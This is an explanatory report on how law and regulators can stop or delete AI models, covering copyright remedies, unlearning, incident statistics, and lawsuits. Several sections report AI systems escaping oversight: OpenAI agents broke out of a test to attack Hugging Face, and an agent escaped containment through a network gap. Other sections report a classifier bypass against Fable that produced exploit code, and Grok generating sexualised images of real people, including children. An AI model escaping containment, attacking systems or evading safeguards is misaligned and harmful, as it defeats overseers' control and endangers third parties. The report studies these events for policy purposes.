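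The Times can argue that the weights are an unlawful copy of its articles, or that they resemble a printing plate. Under the second theory, the form the articles take inside the model matters less, as long as the model can reproduce them. The newspaper's complaint included examples of GPT-4 repeating long passages almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the Times had used contrived prompts to get them. Wilf-Townsend finds it plausible that section 503(b) permits deletion when a model can generate protected text.

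Under the statute, a court "may" order destruction, but it doesn't have to. Courts decide using the four-part *eBay* test, as they do for other permanent injunctions. The Times would have to show that money would not be enough to compensate it and that destruction would not harm the public interest. That would be very hard for a model that hundreds of millions of people use. It would be easier for the models that ran ChatGPT in 2023, but destroying those would achieve little because OpenAI has already replaced them.

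The Times must first prove infringement. OpenAI relies on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and says that training transforms the articles into something new. The case was still undecided when Roberts (2026) examined it in *Disgorgement & Destruction*. Roberts suggests that seeking such strong remedies may simply be a way to force negotiations, which seems likely. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors, for instance, required the company to destroy pirated book files but let it keep its models.

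Destruction under Section 503(b) is also slow, because a judge can order it only as part of a final judgment. Until then, the plaintiffs need the models as evidence. The publishers who want OpenAI's models destroyed, for example, have spent much of the lawsuit keeping OpenAI from deleting evidence.

### Are model weights a copy?

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich answered this question a week apart and seemed to disagree.

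Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country, because making the weights had involved copying Getty's photographs, even if no photograph remained in them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but she held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store Getty's pictures and never had. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about watermarks that appeared in some generated images. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

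GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had better evidence of copying. It showed that ChatGPT would produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics, and that fixing them in the weights was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the text existed only as numerical values spread through the model. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that its users were responsible for the output. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal when the court issued it.

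These decisions conflict less than they appear to. The London judge found that the model in that case did not contain the works, while the Munich court found that the lyrics were still in the model it considered. An American judge could accept both findings. US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. Weights that reliably produce a song's lyrics are arguably a copy of those lyrics, but that doesn't make them a copy of everything else the model learned from.

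Even the Munich court did not order OpenAI to destroy its models. It ordered the company to stop the infringement, disclose information about it and pay damages. German copyright law allows courts to order unlawful copies destroyed, unless that would be disproportionate. The ruling could still force a company to change its weights, because if storing the lyrics is itself an infringement, a filter that stops ChatGPT from displaying them is not enough.

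### A model that is 0.1% unlawful

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the FTC's deletion orders ignore how much the unlawful data contributed to the model. The orders cover anything developed "in whole or in part" from the data, so he calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. He estimates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of GPT-4's reported training data. If OpenAI had no right to use those works, or even one 500-word blog post, the rule would require it to destroy the whole model.

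Suppose a company spent $100 million training a general-purpose model, and 0.1% of the data turns out to be unlawful. Under the existing rule, it must delete the model. It loses at least $100 million, the cost of training a replacement, plus whatever it would have earned in the meantime. A replacement trained on the other 99.9% of the data will probably be almost as good, so the public gains very little from the deletion.

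A proportional rule starts with what the unlawful data contributed. If all data contributed equally, the unlawful share would be worth 0.1% of $100 million, or $100,000. Deletion would cost the company a thousand times as much. Traditional disgorgement would not allow a loss that large, since it takes only the profit a court can trace to the wrong.

The mismatch also affects settlements. A plaintiff whose data was worth $100,000 could threaten deletion and demand almost anything up to $100 million to drop the case. Wilf-Townsend worries that anyone with a tiny claim could bargain this way, but he doesn't object to it when most of the model's value came from the plaintiff's data.

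He would not simply charge the company $100,000 and close the case. Under his test, a judge would first make a rough estimate of how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If it was most of the value, deletion would usually be appropriate. If it was a small part, the judge would ask whether anything else justified deletion:

- *Culpability.* A company that knowingly broke the law, or did so repeatedly, deserves less protection than one that relied on a supplier's assurances.
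- *Balance of hardships.* The judge would compare the harm of keeping the model with the harm of destroying it, including harm to the public. A model that keeps revealing someone's medical history might have to go even if her records were a tiny part of its training data.
- *Alternatives.* Filters, further training or a fee for each infringing output might solve the problem at much lower cost.

Courts already reason this way about buildings. If someone mistakenly builds a few inches over a neighbor's boundary and moving the wall would be very expensive, a judge will often make the builder pay for the strip of land rather than tear the building down. The judge is likely to be much less sympathetic if the builder knew where the boundary was.

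Supporters of model deletion reply that a proportional penalty deters too little. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that companies should learn from deletion that collecting data illegally to train AI is "Not worth it". She has a point. Suppose a license for the unlawful data would have cost $2 million. A company that took the data anyway and later paid a $100,000 penalty would be $1.9 million better off than one that bought the license. If regulators catch only one violation in ten, the penalty has to be about $20 million, ten times the license fee, to cancel the expected gain from taking the data.

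However, $20 million is only a fifth of the cost of deletion. On these numbers, deletion would be the right-sized penalty only if regulators caught about one violation in fifty. The deterrence argument therefore supports fines much larger than the data's share of the model, but it doesn't justify deletion regardless of that share.

Valuation is a harder problem for Wilf-Townsend. The unlawful 0.1% might be hospital records from which the model learned to diagnose rare diseases, and could account for much of what customers pay for. Kaminski objects that Wilf-Townsend's test brings back the valuation disputes that deletion was supposed to avoid. Wilf-Townsend replies that judges need only a rough estimate. A judge can tell that one John Irving novel isn't responsible for most of GPT-4's value without putting an exact price on the novel. Rough estimates work well for very large general models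 and for narrow ones like Everalbum's. But companies often build AI products by adapting a general model with a small, valuable dataset, and rough estimates work less well when that dataset is unlawful.

### A bad origin or a bad effect

All of this assumes that something was wrong with the training data. Christina Lee, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that regulators have been using one name for two remedies. In Jotwell's account of her work, one remedy responds to how a company made a model and is meant to take away the benefit of unlawful data. The other responds to what the model does once people use it, and is closer to a product recall. A recall requires a pattern of dangerous defects in normal or foreseeable use, but not proof that the manufacturer behaved badly.

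The FTC objected to how Rite Aid used face recognition, but its order required the deletion of algorithms developed from the images Rite Aid had collected. The vendors' software, which had produced the false matches, apparently did not have to be deleted unless someone had used those images to develop it.

Lee's distinction matters to people who want to stop dangerous AI. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers may have been trained entirely on lawful data, in which case the theory behind the Cambridge Analytica order would not support destroying it. People who want to stop the agent would need something like a recall, which usually proceeds in steps, from warnings and repairs to a halt in sales. A judge who followed that model would consider changes to the agent long before destroying it.

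Lee is also skeptical of deletion because many companies may contribute to one AI product. If a business misuses another company's model, destroying the model would also punish its maker and every other business that relies on it. She accepts that deletion might be justified when the offense is egregious or the potential harm is very large. That exception could cover a model capable of causing a catastrophe, but a plaintiff would still have to persuade a court that the danger is real and that no smaller remedy would work.

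### How would anyone know the model was gone?

Copying a model costs very little, even if training it was very expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it leaves no trace on the original. An inspector can watch a company erase a file but cannot prove that nobody kept another copy, even if the company never published the weights.

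The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury, but it could also demand records from the company and interview its staff. The order let Everalbum keep material it needed for other legal proceedings, provided it told the FTC exactly what it was keeping and why.

Models derived from the deleted one are harder to trace. A company can train a second model on examples written by the first, then delete the first and still keep much of what it learned. The words "in whole or in part" probably cover the second model, but an outsider would struggle to discover where it came from. Testing a company's public chatbot can reveal that it still behaves like the deleted model, but won't detect a copy that the company uses only internally.

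A court could do better by appointing an expert with access to the company's storage logs and training records. Cheating would also be risky for a large company, since many employees would have to know about a secret model before it could earn much money. Verification is therefore a smaller problem when the aim is to take away a company's profits, but it's a serious one when the aim is to eliminate a dangerous capability, because a single hidden copy would defeat the order.

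### Why unlearning is not a substitute

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Ideally, the company would end up with the model it would have had if it had never used the data. That would suit Wilf-Townsend's approach well, because the company would lose only what the unlawful data had contributed.

Existing methods have fallen well short of this. In a 2024 benchmark called MUSE, which Wilf-Townsend cites, Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models trained on Harry Potter books and news articles. Most reduced the models' ability to recite the text, but all except one left strong signs of what had been in the training data. The methods also often made the models worse at other tasks. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in the same year that compressing a model's weights, a routine way to save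 memory, could bring back much of what the methods had seemed to remove, which suggests that they had hidden the material without erasing it.

Unlearning is also difficult to check. The obvious test is to compare the altered model with one trained without the unlawful data, but unlearning is meant to avoid the cost of training that second model. In the $100 million example, a judge would probably have to accept weaker evidence, such as repeated failed attempts to extract the data.

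Unlearning is even less useful when a model is dangerous because of what it can do. A songwriter can give the court a list of lyrics to remove, but a model's ability to break into computers usually comes from a huge amount of ordinary programming material, most of which the model also needs to write software.

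## Has a deployed AI system ever been withdrawn because the law required it?

Yes, regulators have forced chatbots and driverless cars out of service, and courts have halted a few narrower systems. Perez's study of AI incidents, which has the fullest count, suggests that such orders are rare and that agencies issue more of them than courts do.

### What stopped 241 harmful systems

Perez's 1,213 incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which covers near harms as well as actual ones. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents. They first excluded 187 others in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the 1,213, they then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and what could have stopped it.

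In 972 incidents, or about 80%, nothing did. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

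Agencies and courts together account for 99 stops, which is 41% of all the stops but only 8% of the incidents. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights claims, and 13 on private law, which includes the negligence claims that injured users typically bring against chatbot makers. Perez's examples of court-ordered stops are much narrower than a halt to ChatGPT would be. A Brazilian court stopped face recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022, and an Italian court made the delivery company Deliveroo change an algorithm that ranked its riders.

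The 80% figure overstates how many harmful systems stayed in use, because Perez counts only stops that interrupted a harm in progress. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez still counts the incident as one with no stop.

Perez also asked what was missing in the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system. He found that a stop was possible in principle in all of them. In 340, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, either the legal authority to stop it (506 incidents) or the technology (126) was missing. His main example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but no institution had the job of suspending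 it.

The pattern reverses for systems that act on their own. Among incidents where an element was missing, that element was authority in 87% of those involving the least autonomous systems but only 14% of those involving the most autonomous. The 14% figure is based on just 35 incidents. In 30 of them, the technology was missing. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, which is too few to say much about the agents that worry Florida.

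Some of these findings are more reliable than others. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. After adjusting for chance, Perez reports agreement scores of 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This measure tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. He then rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the classifications of five. The database includes only publicly reported incidents, so it may omit systems that their owners quietly switched off.

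The basic count holds up fairly well despite these problems. If Perez had resolved the contested cases the other way, the share of incidents with no stop would have risen to about 86%. The finding about missing authority is less certain. He has no agreement score for the split between law and technology, and he used a fixed rule to classify deepfakes spread through online platforms as a legal gap. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is detecting deepfakes would classify many incidents as a technology gap instead.

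### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Perez's data end in May 2026, a month before the most important American case. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected cybersecurity organizations, but Fable had extra safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

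Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards. Amazon shared their report with administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat, an Anthropic source told Axios, but Anthropic left them up.

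According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the formal directive at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., less than five hours later, users had lost access to Fable, a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic had refused an urgent government request that afternoon. It complied only after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the demand a legal order, in a letter threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and then did so within hours. This is the clearest example so far of the law, rather than pressure alone, taking a leading model out of use. The directive formally barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users.

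### Did the law really require it?

At first nobody outside the government and the company knew which law Lutnick had used. Perez still describes the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated, but according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation.

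Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department had never used that power before, according to an export-control expert cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. The other lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied this second provision to foreign nationals everywhere, so even a Canadian nurse needed a license to use Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this reach unprecedented.

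More fundamentally, using Fable may not involve an export at all. Export rules cover the release of technology to a foreign person, even inside the United States, but someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never receives the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote access to software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

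The government's best reply is probably that enough access to a model could amount to a transfer of the technology, because of distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a second model on the answers. But according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, the export rules don't treat giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover its source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing the program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

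Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. Writing before the letter became public, he thought the legal framework plausible, and suggested that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped people carry out cyberattacks. He also thought export law applied most clearly to the weights. But Anthropic's users never receive the weights, so controlling the weights alone would have affected the company's foreign employees and left Fable online for everyone else, which was not what the government wanted.

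No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington, DC, on June 23, asking the court to vacate the order. It dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The government therefore got the model withdrawn by sending a letter, but it remains unclear whether the law authorized that letter. A company facing criminal penalties has little reason to disobey an order just because its legal basis is uncertain, and this one worked as well as an order with a firm legal basis would have.

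### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic objected to the factual basis as well as the process. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the exercise, every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over such a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

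David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a much more alarming account, saying that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pause the model. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't reach Mythos's level.

Anthropic's tests are strong evidence that the demonstrated bypass added little danger, but weaker evidence about the danger from later bypasses. Because Fable and Mythos were the same model underneath, an attacker who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos, which no rival could match at cyberattacks. Nobody had found such a universal bypass despite thousands of hours of testing, but Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually. A cautious official could reasonably have worried about that, but the same reason for worry existed on June 9, when the government knew of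 the release and, according to a source close to Anthropic, did not object.

The administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic made the order harder to trust. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House pressed Lutnick on the evidence for the order. They asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

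Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and had not needed a review by other agencies, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which seems at odds with Kessler's answer.

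### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Outsiders can't tell whether the classifier, the promises or the political pressure mattered most.

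The promises have no public end date, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, points out that his letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. The firm has an interest in this argument, but it's a good one. Although the order ended after 18 days, it left the government with continuing influence over the company's future releases.

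### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Three years earlier, Italy had used privacy law to remove ChatGPT from the country. On March 30, 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT stated falsehoods about real people, and that nothing kept young children off the service. ChatGPT could hardly serve people in Italy without processing their data, so the order amounted to a ban. OpenAI began blocking Italian users the next day.

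In April, the Garante set out what OpenAI would have to change. The company added an age check, clearer privacy information and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company said it would appeal. OpenAI never had to delete the model, and the version that returned had been trained on the same data the Garante had complained about.

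Many people also seem to have got around the block and returned to ChatGPT well before the Garante allowed it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' activity on the coding site GitHub in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks increased.

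The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became enormously popular in January 2025. It asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On January 30, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores, but early reports found that people in Italy could still reach the website. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, and the order did nothing about the copies people ran on their own computers. (Those copies were arguably no concern of a privacy regulator anyway, since they send DeepSeek nothing.)

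The same regulator issued both orders under the same law. OpenAI had paying customers in Italy and wanted to keep doing business across Europe, so it had good reason to obey. DeepSeek had much less to lose there. Chinese companies do sometimes cooperate with foreign regulators. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea that February after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, and resumed them in April after making changes.

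### Grok's images and Cruise's cars

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok often did, and some of the images showed children. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12. California's attorney general sent xAI a letter on January 16 demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images.

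By then X had already limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers (January 9) and said Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing (January 14). Reporters soon found that Grok's separate app would still make some of these pictures. Malaysia restored access on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, after the company promised further safeguards.

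Only two of these official actions blocked access to Grok, one for about two weeks and the other for about three. The others targeted one feature. X changed that feature while it faced government threats and public disgust in many countries, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the law. But the episode supports the view that regulators can get a dangerous feature changed much more easily than they can get a whole model withdrawn.

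California's action against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had more lasting effects. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and started to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later.

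Under the suspension, Cruise could still test cars with a human behind the wheel, but it never resumed driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The state's order alone did not end the company, which also lost its chief executive and faced federal investigations into what it had told regulators about the crash.

The department could act so quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. It could suspend the permits immediately, and Cruise then had to show why it should get them back. A plaintiff seeking an injunction, by contrast, has to persuade a judge first. The Garante's order and Lutnick's letter worked more like the permit suspension, because both took effect before the company argued its case. This helps explain why agencies have been able to pull whole systems from use while courts have mostly dealt with narrower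 ones. It also means a mistaken agency order can do a lot of damage before anyone reviews it.

### When companies stop themselves

Private decisions are the largest group in Perez's count. Companies withdraw AI systems more often than that count suggests, because they also do it for ordinary business reasons. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its 2016 release, after it began posting racist messages. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 because the company had newer models to offer, despite protests from users who had grown attached to GPT-4o.

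OpenAI's recent pauses went further, since they halted the development of new models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported a new rule on August 18. If monitoring software raises an alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

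The second pause came after an agent in a training run escaped on September 20, using a gap in OpenAI's network filtering to reach a public chatbot on the internet. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools. OpenAI abandoned the run where the escape happened and planned to start a new one. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers continued to operate normally.

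These halts are good evidence that a frontier company can stop training without shutting down its products. They also show that stopping one misbehaving agent is harder than stopping a research program. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. In November, the company said a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

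Thirty-five seconds is impressive, but it is measured from when someone gives the order. If the September alert had arrived just as slowly, the agent could have had up to 18 minutes before a person looked at it, plus however long that person took to decide. Cutting off the output also doesn't retrieve anything the agent has already posted or sent elsewhere. A delay of minutes hardly matters to a court that wants to end a training run, but it could matter a great deal to someone whose computer the agent is attacking.

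The pauses are weaker evidence of whether a court can make a company stop. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company therefore set the test and decided when it had passed.

Plaintiffs can still make some use of the pauses. Under American rules of evidence, they generally can't cite a safety measure that a company took after an accident as proof of negligence, because that might discourage companies from taking such measures. But they can cite it to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that. OpenAI would therefore find it very difficult to argue that it can't halt training, but it could still argue that it did nothing wrong and that no law obliges it to halt again.

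A company may also hold back a system under government pressure, without a legal order. In late June, while Fable was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials, then released it widely in July. Perez describes the company as complying under protest. OpenAI had received no directive, and the president's executive order of June 2 had expressly declined to authorize mandatory approval of new models. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told the House in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

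## What do lawsuits change when no judge orders a stop?

A lawsuit can change a company's behavior even if the plaintiff never gets an injunction. The company may fear a large payout, want to keep its internal messages out of court, or have trouble finding insurance. It may also settle on terms that a judge would not have imposed.

### When paying is cheaper than changing

In the simplest model of liability, a company changes its conduct when the change costs less than the damages it would avoid. The expected payout from a lawsuit is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. Suppose a small chatbot company earns $5 million of its $50 million annual revenue from minors, and would lose that $5 million by blocking them. If it expects one lawsuit a year over a minor's death, with a 25% chance of paying $40 million, its expected payout is $10 million a year, so it should block them.

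Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue also earns a tenth of it from minors. Blocking them would cost $2 billion a year, so doing so would make financial sense only if it prevented more than 200 such lawsuits a year.

A larger company has more users, so it will probably harm more people. If lawsuits grew in line with revenue, this company would face 400 a year, expect to pay $4 billion, and block minors too. Large revenue therefore weakens liability only when lawsuits grow more slowly than revenue. They often do, because many injured people never sue and a rich company can afford to fight each case for years.

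The cost of the particular change also matters a great deal. With an expected payout of $10 million per lawsuit, the large company's options might look like this:

| Change | Cost per year | Lawsuits it must prevent to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Adding parental controls | $30 million | 3 |
| Blocking minors | $2 billion | 200 |
| Delaying the next model by a year | $5 billion | 500 |

Based on these numbers, we should expect lawsuits to lead the largest AI companies to add many warnings, age checks and filters, but to delay very few models.

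Liability also does little to deter the worst outcomes, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm would be $100 billion. But a company worth $850 billion, roughly Florida's figure for OpenAI, would expect to lose at most $8.5 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is one of the better arguments for stopping a dangerous model in advance instead of relying on damages afterwards.

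### Internal documents and insurance

Before trial, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, a process called discovery. A company that could easily afford the damages may still settle to avoid discovery. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, and three weeks of testimony exposed the founders' fears and ambitions (Michigan Public, 2026).

Plaintiffs can also use what companies and their employees have already disclosed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite warnings from whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. For a damages suit, that claim is unusually close to the development work that Florida wants halted.

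An insurer that charges less for safer products gives companies a reason to improve theirs, but one that charges everyone the same only spreads the cost. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Either amount is small compared with the claims OpenAI could face. The newspaper reported the next month that several insurers were asking American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A company without insurance has more reason to be careful, but it may be unable to pay the people it harms.

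### Garcia and the collapse of Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to one of its chatbots. She also sued the app's founders and Google, which had rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

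In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product, which opens its maker to claims over a defective design. Garcia could sue Google too, as the maker of a component (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). The claim against Google was valuable because Google could pay a judgment that would have ruined Character.AI.

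In July, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early. In January 2026, they agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they have not published. As a result, no appeals court has reviewed Conway's ruling on speech.

Character.AI made large changes in the meantime. It announced new protections for minors around the time Garcia sued, and gave teenagers a separate model that December. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This went much further than adding a warning, because it removed teenagers' main reason to use the app.

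Garcia's suit probably contributed to the ban, but it is hard to say how much. By the time Character.AI announced it, other families had sued, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and the FTC had opened an inquiry into seven companies over chatbots' effects on children. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It is fairly safe to conclude that legal pressure as a whole caused the ban, though nobody has shown that a single lawsuit did.

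Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But its finances suggest that lawsuits were not the main problem, and that it would have been in serious trouble without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying figures from 404 Media, puts its highest monthly revenue at $5.3 million. In the first eight months of 2026, it spent an average of about $7 million a month on computing alone. Losing teenage users probably made the situation worse.

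Character.AI's bankruptcy has not taken its chatbots offline. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won an auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, and it plans to keep the service running. The sale still needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of most claims against the seller. Lawsuits can therefore help put an AI company out of business while its system keeps running under a new owner who may owe the plaintiffs nothing.

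The sale gave the states another chance to ask for limits. In October, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft contract included none of their nine conditions. Character.AI said in December that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. By then, 42 attorneys general had filed objections arguing that the buyer should also have to keep the company's original privacy promises, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026).

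### Raine and ChatGPT's parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. They alleged that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the company never ended the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards.

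On the day the parents sued, OpenAI publicly described how it wanted ChatGPT to handle people in crisis. A week later it promised parental controls within a month, and released them on September 29. The company said this work was already under way, but that recent tragedies had persuaded it to share more about its plans immediately.

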